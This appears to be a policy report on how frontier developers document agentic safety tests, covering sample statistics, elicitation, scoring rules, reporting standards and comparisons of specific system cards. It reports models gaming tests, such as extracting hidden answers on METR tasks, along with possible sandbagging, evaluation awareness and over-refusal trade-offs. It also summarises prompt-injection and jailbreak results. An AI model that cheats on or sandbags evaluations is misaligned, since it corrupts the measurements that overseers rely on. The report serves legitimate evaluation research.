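[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing small samples, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. The model or the set-up may well have improved, but these two results alone can't establish it. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the same rate as 3 in 10, the interval would narrow to about 22% to 40%.

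Cards also need to distinguish the chance of success in one run from the chance of at least one success in several. If a model has a 30% chance of success per run, it has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of failing ten independent runs in a row, and so about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at the bottom of the interval, with an 11% chance per run, it would succeed at least once in ten runs about 69% of the time.

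For an attacker who can retry easily and undetected, the 97% chance of at least one success matters most. If the defenders would notice the first failed attempt, the 30% chance of success on a single attempt is more relevant. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time for the same reason, in which case more attempts won't help.

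### Elicitation effort

A card that states the scaffold and the budget may still omit how hard the testers worked to improve the result. They may have used their first prompt unchanged, or spent weeks studying failures and rewriting instructions. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the possible effect with a hypothetical model that scores 47.3% with a standard set-up, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also gets more resources and testers keep the best of five responses. A developer that published only the first score would be reporting a real measurement, but readers could learn little from it about the model's upper limit.

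Evaluators can't try every elicitation method, so they need a way to judge the failures that remain. In its guidelines, METR (2024) proposed that they start with basic elicitation, then treat remaining failures that seem easy to fix differently from the rest. For example, if a model fails ten tasks only because it formats its commands badly, a modestly skilled user could probably fix that. METR wanted to estimate what moderate effort could achieve without making evaluators do all the work.

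A phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" is too vague to show how thorough the testers' work was. Useful details include the staff hours, the prompts and tools they tried, the data they used for any extra training, and whether they were still improving the results when they stopped.

### Scoring rules and cheating

OSWorld 2.0 measures how well a model operates a computer, and its scores depend on whether testers give partial credit or count only fully completed tasks. If every task had ten steps, a model that got eight right in each would score 80% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. The full-completion score is the relevant one for an office that wants finished expense reports. The partial-credit score may matter more for a threat assessment, since a human attacker could supply the missing steps.

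The treatment of cheating had an even larger effect on METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model runs. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR measures how often the model completes each task and estimates the task length at which success falls to 50%.

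METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

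| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

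Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures follows the task's rules but may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them can bias the sample toward tasks where cheating was difficult or unnecessary.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A card that quoted only "11.3 hours" would omit both the uncertainty and the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

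The effect of cheating on scores varies from test to test. In the changelog of its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered one score from 53.1% to 53.0% after improved detection found three more cases. Readers can't guess whether cheating changed a score by a tenth of a point or multiplied it by twenty, so the card should define cheating, explain how testers looked for it, report how often they found it, and give the score under at least one other scoring rule. The card should also include the test instructions, since METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

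### Human comparisons and contamination

Developers should report how well people do on the same tasks, because a score of 60% is weak if specialists average 90% and strong if they average 40%. They should also report how many people took part, how they recruited them, what tools they gave them, how long the people worked and whether they had a reason to try hard. Giving people one hour for tasks that normally take a day can make even a weak model look superhuman.

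The figure for human performance is sometimes only an estimate. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card, as quoted on thezvi, describes an exercise in which expert teams worked on biology problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, and most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. These are informed judgements, but a control group working without the model would provide stronger evidence of how much time it saved.

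A test is contaminated if its tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data, which can make the model look better than it is. Suppose solutions to 10 of 50 tasks are online, and the model completes 9 of those 10 and 11 of the other 40. Its overall score is 40%, but its score on the tasks without public solutions is 27.5%. This gap gives readers a reason to prefer the lower figure, although it doesn't prove contamination, because the tasks with public solutions might be easier. Readers can see the gap only if the developer reports the two groups separately.

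### Evaluation awareness

Even a well-documented test may not predict what a model will do outside it. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to be sure results mean much beyond the test setting. One reason is evaluation awareness, which can affect capability tests as well as propensity tests. A model might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous skills, either on human instructions or by its own choice. Anthropic raised both possibilities in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

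OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. People often assume the opposite, that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often any one of them would misbehave.

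A card needs to report both how often a model recognised the test and how that changed its behaviour. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the Mythos 5.2 card is weak on the second point. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema finds little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

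It is difficult to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Comparing transcripts that show awareness with those that don't could mislead, because the most artificial scenarios may both reveal the test and provoke odd behaviour. Testers could instead make a scenario more realistic without changing the decision the model faces, or compare a test with similar situations in real use, as OpenAI did.

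In its external review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

### The result that would have crossed the threshold

When a developer uses a test to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, readers also need to know which result would have changed the decision. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the company's second biology threshold. Writing on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what kind of higher number would have crossed the threshold.

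If nobody decides in advance how large an increase matters, a developer can dismiss each increase as slightly too small. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability and whether they chose them before the test. In one hypothetical example, a score below the 60% that novices achieve is strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only weak evidence for that skill and leads to more testing.

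The sample has to be large enough for the rule. Suppose a developer decides that a success rate below 10% on a network attack would be reassuring. Ten failures in ten attempts would not be enough, because the 95% interval for the success rate would still reach 28%. The developer would need about 35 failures in a row to bring the upper end below 10%.

### STREAM, audit cards and Evaluation Cards

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting this information. STREAM is the most detailed about dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to write it. Its 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks cover the threat that a test represents, how the test was built and graded, which model was tested and how its capabilities were elicited, the results, the comparison with human performance,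 and the developer's interpretation.

Each STREAM criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth a full point, so a grader can compare reports item by item. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applies the standard to three reports that predate it. STREAM also covers some of the decision-making, such as how long the safety team had to consider the results and whether anyone seriously disagreed.

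Under STREAM, only information in the card counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in another paper. That rule would penalise companies that divide their evidence between a card and a separate risk report, but it lets readers find everything in one place. The standard grades only the reporting, so a card could earn every point with a poor test if it included enough information for an expert to see that the test was poor.

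Audit cards are meant to show who tested a model and under what constraints. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) based *Audit Cards* on 25 papers and interviews with ten experts. They recommend that evaluators justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. Evaluators would also describe their expertise, the scope and method of the test, their access to the model, their computing resources and time, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. A developer can include this information in an existing system card instead of publishing another document.

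Staufer and colleagues also include "obsolescence criteria", the conditions under which a result goes out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning, new system components or a new use. These criteria resemble the EU code's triggers for updating a Model Report.

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues published in June 2026, are intended to spare evaluators another form to fill in. The software collects and combines published results with information about benchmarks and models, then flags settings that are missing and scores that may not be comparable. It links each score to the exact benchmark, subset and metric behind it. The underlying framework draws on 52 papers and 730 recommendations, and covers a test from design to maintenance.

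When Reuel and colleagues applied the software to public results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers supplied none of those settings and the outside parties supplied 16.6%. The figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, not just agentic ones, and the software may have missed details that exist outside its sources.

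### What agentic tests add

Much of STREAM also applies to agentic tests outside chemistry and biology. For agentic tests, McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to report the number of subtasks, the success criteria, the scaffold, the tools and the execution environment. Their checklist has no item on cheating, contamination or evaluation awareness. The table lists their requirements alongside the further details that the examples above suggest.

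| Fact | What STREAM requires | What an agentic result also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The version tested, with an estimate of any gap from the released one | The version behind each score, if testers used several |
| Safeguards | Those active in the test, and any efforts to bypass them | Any monitor or approval step that could stop a run |
| Scaffold and tools | A description of both and of the environment | The number of runs that failed because of a fault |
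| Internet access | Whether the model had tools such as web search | The sites it could reach and whether testers checked its visits |
| Budget | Limits on time or tokens | The number of runs that reached the limit |
| Attempts | Number of runs and statistical uncertainty | Success per run and over repeated tries |
| Elicitation | Methods, prompts and any fine-tuning | Failures that a better scaffold could probably fix |
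| Human comparison | Participants, resources, time and incentives, or a reason for having none | Whether people had the same tools as the agent |
| Scoring | Success criteria and how testers applied them | Full and partial credit; the definition, detection and rate of cheating; the score under another rule |
| Contamination | No item | Separate results for tasks with public solutions |
| Evaluation awareness | No item | How often it occurred and its effect on behaviour |
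| Threshold | Results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer fixed them beforehand | The number of runs needed to rule a capability out |

The framework behind Evaluation Cards fills part of the gap with a group of items on "contamination, gaming & awareness", but the software shows only information that is likely to appear in published sources. Its reproducibility check mainly uses settings such as the prompt template, the maximum output length and the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Those settings may be enough to repeat a test that consists of one question and one answer, but repeating an agentic test also requires the scaffold, the tools and the computer's starting state.

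To make two agentic tests comparable, someone has to run both models under the same conditions, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with its standard harness. A standard that only requires developers to fill in the same fields can't do this. If one company allows its agent ten hours and another allows one, disclosing the time limits doesn't remove the difference.

### Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026

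Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its capabilities. The company writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

Anthropic mainly recommends choosing a measure that matches the harm. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals but fail people who needed support. Ryan reports that the company therefore recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The same reasoning applies to agents. An email assistant that never opens a message can't be compromised by a prompt injection in one, so its resistance score means little unless the card also includes how many ordinary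 tasks it completed.

Anthropic also wants tests to cover long conversations, because people can extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may respond badly to the fifth. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* connects this to models that use tools, run code and keep context over many steps. An agent can likewise behave well for fifty steps and then delete the wrong folder.

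Ryan writes that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result. It also suggests pairing measurement specialists with subject experts, who know which risks are realistic and what a good response looks like. The overlap with STREAM suggests that a leading developer and its outside critics largely agree on good practice. But the recommendations don't oblige Anthropic or anyone else to include these details in a card.

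### When detail could do harm

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. If a company publishes its test tasks, future models may train on them, which would make later scores less reliable. A detailed account of how testers got around a safeguard could help others do the same. The arguments about weapons records and competitors for keeping the EU's reports confidential also apply here.

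McCaslin and colleagues propose controlled disclosure. The developer leaves the sensitive details out of the card, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement about what it saw. The developer can still publish a sample task with the dangerous parts redacted, to give readers an idea of its difficulty. Under STREAM, a developer that follows this procedure loses no points for what it withholds. Staufer and colleagues also recommend redacting confidential parts of an audit card.

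In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that it can't make all of its safety information public. It has started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This lets specialists examine material that would be dangerous to post online, but everyone else has to trust that the specialists judged it well and that Anthropic showed them everything relevant.

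Developers have strong reasons to keep task content, weapons transcripts and methods of bypassing safeguards secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold most of the facts in the table. An attacker gains very little from learning that testers made ten attempts, that six runs reached the token limit, or that a model cheated in a fifth of its runs. A developer can publish those numbers even when every task in the test has to stay secret.

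## What developers report about agentic testing

Developers publish many of the numbers that readers need, but a card may include them for one test and omit them for the next. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all released new models in August and September 2026. Their documents differ in where they are published, how long they are and how fully they describe each test.

### The five developers' documents

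Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 as a PDF on 22 September, the day it released the model, and linked to it from *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic reports agentic results in several chapters of its cards. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, has more than 200 pages. Its "Agentic safety" chapter has 13 pages on malicious use and prompt injection. Hacking tests are in the cyber chapter, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring are in the alignment chapter, and tests of programming and office work are under capabilities.

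OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page that opens with a seven-point safety overview. Free Systems, which runs the site *Model Cards*, counts about 28,000 words in it. Google reports the full results for Gemini 4 Argon in a 217-page safety report and summarizes them in a 14-page model card, a division Google DeepMind describes on its frontier safety page. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a blog post published on 13 October, also presents the company's approach.

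xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a PDF from April, covers malicious use and loss of control, followed by dual-use capabilities in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Grok 4.20 has two modes, one of which uses a single agent, and xAI also advertises the model's multi-agent abilities. The card for such a model needs to give the mode behind each result, because several agents working side by side can try more approaches in an hour than one can. xAI has since released Grok 4.6, and Free Systems includes its August card in the set.

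The set also has cards for three Meta models, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.2 from August and Muse Spark 1.3 from September. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports that Meta's documentation for Llama 4, an older model, emphasised environmental footprint, safeguards, critical risks and fine-tuning.

The table compares the agentic tests in the documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

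| Model | Agentic tests | Safeguards during the tests | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Malicious coding and computer-use requests, influence campaigns, prompt injection, cyberattacks, a behavioural audit | Production safeguards off for malicious requests; a helpful-only version for influence campaigns | METR and Frontier Design |
| GPT-6 Astra | Harmful agentic requests, prompt injection, destructive actions in browsers and workplaces, misaligned actions in coding tasks | System-level safeguards off for harmful requests | Gray Swan, and outside testers who tried to get round the model's refusals |
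| Gemini 4 Argon | Cyberattacks, prompt injection, cheating and overreach, evasion of oversight | Threshold findings describe the model without mitigations | Independent testers on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; the US government had a voluntary route to early access |

Customers can compare models' skill across companies more easily than their safety. Google and Anthropic both report results on DeepSWE v1.1, which tests long software engineering tasks, and on AutomationBench, which tests work across common business functions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE and ranked first on AutomationBench with only 51.3%, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

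Companies mostly report results from their own safety tests. Anthropic ran the majority of its Mythos 5.1 tests in-house, and OpenAI builds many of its own from difficult conversations in its products. Both also use an outside prompt-injection test by Gray Swan, a security company that attacks models to find their weaknesses.

### Malicious requests in the Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 would help people misuse it as an agent, both in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in a setting where the model operates a computer. Some requests were malicious, some were dual-use and some were harmless security work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) gives examples from what appear to be the same tests on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The malicious coding requests included creating malware, helping to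 flood websites with traffic and building software to monitor people without their consent. The computer-use requests included surveillance and unauthorised data collection. The permitted tasks included analysing the results of a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system.

The testers left off the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with dual-use and harmless tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often. The executive summary gives this ranking without the rates. According to figures from October, Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of harmful computer-use requests. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share, so it must have failed to refuse more than 17% of them.

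The two findings probably have a common cause, since a model that is less likely to treat requests as malicious will comply with more legitimate requests and more malicious ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many requests are malicious. Suppose a strict model refuses 90% of malicious requests and 10% of legitimate ones, while a lenient model refuses 80% and 2%. If 10 of every 10,000 requests are malicious, the strict model refuses 999 legitimate requests and lets 1 malicious request through, while the lenient model refuses about 200 and lets 2 through. Many people would prefer the lenient model at that rate. If 1,000 are malicious, though, the lenient model lets 200 through and the strict model 100, so the case for the lenient model is weaker.

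Anthropic tested the model without the safeguards that normally apply when customers use it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), a classifier in production screens a coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out, and Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. These measures could stop some of the requests that Opus 5.5 accepts, but Anthropic would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on to find out how many.

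Anthropic concluded that the cyber safeguards for Opus 5.5 were about as robust as those for Fable 5.1. It also chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) while it works on making its classifiers block fewer legitimate requests. The case for releasing the model therefore depends heavily on the classifiers, at least for cyberattacks, and a low refusal rate by the model itself matters less than it would without them.

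Anthropic's announcement gives more prominence to an automated audit of the model's behaviour in simulated situations. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios, and Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Anthropic says in the announcement that it extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and admits that the testing still has limits. Opus 5.5 can have the best overall result on the audit and still have the lowest refusal rate in the misuse test. The audit may matter more to someone who plans to leave the agent alone with a large code base, but a company that lets strangers give the agent instructions should also look at the refusals.

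Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test in the card. The announcement summarized this as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". Opus 5 had left little room for improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against it in none of 129 scenarios in a test of browser agents. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the 95% interval for the attackers' success rate reaches 2.9%, so the test could easily miss a small difference between two good models. Anthropic also notes that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some situations.

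### Prompt injection in the Astra card

OpenAI tested Astra against two kinds of prompt injection. In what it calls a direct attack, a user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or an app's developer. An indirect attack comes through outside material, such as a web page. For its internal tests, OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated system that looks for ways to break a model's defences.

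The main measure is the "defender success rate", how often the model resists an attack, averaged over queries. On indirect attacks, Astra scored 99.79%, up from 96.23%, apparently the score of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that successful attacks fell from about 38 per 1,000 queries to 2. On direct attacks, Astra scored 99.99%. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its most robust model yet against prompt injection.

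Repeated attempts raise an attacker's odds here too. With a 0.21% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time. But if all the successful attacks came from one unusual type of web page, an attacker might succeed every time or never, depending on whether they knew about it. A reader would need the results by scenario to tell these cases apart.

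The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Astra's 0.21% is about a tenth of Opus 5's rate, but an attacker with a 0.21% chance per attempt would have a 3.1% chance of succeeding within 15 independent attempts, which is worse than 2.0%. The two companies used different attacks, so neither comparison shows which model is safer.

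OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training to teach Astra to resist attacks. A high score against GPT-Red could therefore mean either that Astra has become harder to fool in general or that it has learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. OpenAI addresses this problem in its tests of known jailbreaks, where half of the prompts came from an attacker that it had kept out of training. It mentions no such attacker in its account of the internal prompt-injection tests. The Gray Swan test is more informative on this point because an outside company developed the attacks.

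In the Astra card, OpenAI also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. That is a sensible reason to drop them, but readers can no longer follow the same measure across several generations of models. OpenAI warns that most scores from earlier cards are not directly comparable with the new ones, and that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

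### Attempts, budgets and uncertainty

OpenAI gives more of the necessary detail for its jailbreak tests than for its internal prompt-injection tests. The table on known jailbreaks includes 95% confidence intervals. In a harder test, attackers adjust their strategy over several turns, and OpenAI reports how the model's success rate changes with the number of attempts allowed. With ten attempts, the model succeeds only if it resists all ten. The text on indirect prompt injection gives neither a confidence interval nor the number of attempts.

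Anthropic's reporting on Haiku 5.5 shows why raw counts are useful. In a test on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages, Haiku 5.5 executed code of its choice in 4 of 410 runs, according to Help Net Security. Readers can use those counts to calculate a success rate of about 1% and a 95% interval from 0.4% to 2.5%. In another test, of multi-stage cyber operations, Opus 5.5 solved 67.6% of the challenges, Sonnet 5.5 solved 46.1%, and a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 solved 3.3%. These gaps are large enough to matter under almost any assumption, but readers can't calculate intervals from the percentages alone.

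A ratio can be hard to interpret without the counts behind it. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's use, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The safety overview at the start of the card gives this ratio but not the number of flags, and the precision of the comparison depends on the number of flags, not the number of tasks. A difference between 100 and 200 flags would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but if the counts were 10 and 20, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time even if both models misbehaved equally often.

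Token budgets have also become harder to compare. Google raised the maximum output from 64,000 tokens for earlier models to one million for Argon, according to The Indian Express. If testers let each model use its full allowance, Argon can produce about 16 times as many tokens, and part of any gain over earlier models would come from that.

Google DeepMind's Argon report has separate sections on elicitation for cyberattacks and manipulation, and one on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the weapons tests. Many shorter cards ignore these topics. The shorter Argon document is less helpful on at least one point. As thezvi quotes it, red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase that doesn't specify what the thresholds were.

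### Results that would have changed the decision

Anthropic comes closest to a numerical threshold in its assessment of AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, it writes that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Readers can check later cards for such a doubling, although someone still has to decide how much of any acceleration is due to AI and how long it must last to count as sustained.

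Anthropic has no comparable number for novel chemical and biological weapons. It decided that Opus 5.5 fell short of that threshold because the model still had several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Readers can at least check whether the next model still has them.

A model can also score within the range associated with a risk threshold without changing the developer's conclusion. One of Anthropic's tests scores how well a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence campaign. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaign targeted simulated people, who may be easier or harder to influence than real ones. Opus 5.5 later scored slightly below Mythos 5.1 on this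 test.

Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets would be simulated. If a high score can lead only to further testing, the company should say so beforehand. Otherwise, it will appear to question only worrying results.

OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cyber capability. It describes this level in words, as a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The description is specific enough for experts to argue about, but "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement. That matters more for the next model that comes close to the threshold than for one that OpenAI says has crossed it.

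Google's "cannot rule out" wording for Argon is more cautious and harder to test. One of the thresholds it applies to, for what Google calls stealth and situational awareness, is a Tracked Capability Level, a category Google added to its safety framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, explains that reaching such a level triggers an assessment and proportionate precautions before a model gets to the more serious Critical Capability Level. The advantage is that Google can act early without having to prove that a danger exists, but a reader can't tell which score would have led Google to say that Argon had reached a threshold or was nowhere near one.

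All three companies increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. On thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that this approach works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the decisions so far reasonable but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". In *Claude Opus 5*, also on thezvi, he raised a related objection to an earlier card, writing that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

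The companies can reasonably defend relying on judgement instead of a fixed cut-off. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, its score can't show whether it is dangerous, and a fixed cut-off could force a bad decision if the test turns out to be faulty. But a developer that relies on judgement can still describe, before testing, the kind of evidence that would change its conclusion.

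### Google's choice of comparison models

Mowshowitz accuses Google of picking whichever older model makes Argon look better by comparison. For the accusation to hold, the Argon report must switch between Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September, and Google must have chosen the comparison to suit the result.

Google appears to compare Argon with different models in different places. According to Mowshowitz's summary on thezvi, Google compares it with 3.1 Pro on avoiding forbidden content. He also quotes Google as writing, in one section of the report, that Argon "significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests."

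The claim about motive needs more evidence. Mowshowitz considers sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, the clearest case. Suppose Argon gave sycophantic answers 8% of the time, 3.1 Pro 12% and 3.8 Flash 6%. Argon would look better in a chart with only 3.1 Pro and worse in a chart with only 3.8 Flash. To establish selective reporting, a critic would need the missing model's score on the same version of the test and the same pattern on several measures. The quoted passages don't include such scores.

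Google could have changed the comparison for innocent reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash is more recent, while 3.1 Pro belongs to a more expensive product line and may be the model some customers would replace. Google may also have introduced some tests too late to run them on the older model. It could remove most of the suspicion by including both models in every table and marking missing scores.

Anthropic also varies which models it uses for comparison. In the executive summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic compares the model with Mythos 5.1 on weapons and AI research, with both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on cyberattacks, and with Opus 5 alone on prompt injection. Three weeks earlier, it had called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an outside prompt-injection test, so Mythos 5.1 would have been the tougher comparison. The same summary includes comparisons in which Opus 5.5 does worse, such as those on illegal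 substances and on conversations about surveillance, which is some evidence against a policy of always choosing a weaker model for comparison. In its safety overview, OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol throughout.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

For the Atlas, published in December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They classified the coverage of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. According to a caption in the paper, safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%".

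The paper's figures only partly support that caption. About 65% of the cards include safety evaluations, about 60% cover bias and fairness, and about 60% cover out-of-scope uses. Of the figures in the text, only the one for interpretability, at about 20%, is below half. The evidence is stronger that many cards that mentioned safety tests or bias treated them superficially. The sample also includes models of many kinds and sizes. A small image classifier can't act as an agent, so the lack of an agentic test in its card is not a disclosure failure.

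Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models with an automated process. Software searched for public documents on each topic, and three language models judged by majority vote how complete the information was. It cost less than $3 in total, so a regulator could afford to repeat it whenever a developer changes a card. The researchers gave the most weight to safety. Together, the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points on deceptive behaviour and 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft scored about 80% overall, while most providers scored below 60%.

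These percentages depend on which topics the researchers listed and how they weighted them. Model architecture and jailbreak resistance are each worth four points, while red-teaming results are worth one. The paper refers to 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. None of them requires an agentic test or details of the scaffold, tools or number of attempts, so a developer could get full marks without testing its model as an agent.

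### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and then change the model, remove its safeguards or put it in a new scaffold. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had some safety-specific information, but only 106 had an acceptable-use policy.

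The researchers searched the cards for safety-related words, using a classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found words about information security for 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for 256, and about harmful bias for 183. These counts are upper limits on the number of cards with relevant tests, because a sentence that forbids using a model to build weapons contains the same words as a report of a weapons test.

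Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, but no test procedure, examples of failures or description of the conditions under which safety gets worse. Such warnings don't help a company that wants to build an agent decide which tools the model can safely use.

The amount of governance-related language in a card had almost no relationship with downloads. The developer mattered much more. Cards by the same developer tended to resemble each other, so the 500 cards do not represent 500 independent decisions about disclosure. Because Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, one change to the company's standard text could shift the totals considerably.

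Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that records where a model came from, because a model trained on an older model's answers can pick up the older one's way of refusing requests. The developer would also have to describe how it trained the model to behave safely and how it tested the result. A company building an agent on the model could use the card as a starting point, but would still need to test its own combination of model, scaffold and tools.

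### Frontier cards and their length

Free Systems covers fewer documents than a keyword count does, but in more depth. It has 28 cards from nine companies, including nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic and one from xAI. Visitors can compare models, look at the evidence for their safety and find gaps in the reporting. The set doesn't include Opus 5.5 or Argon, so visitors can't use it to compare their documents with Astra's.

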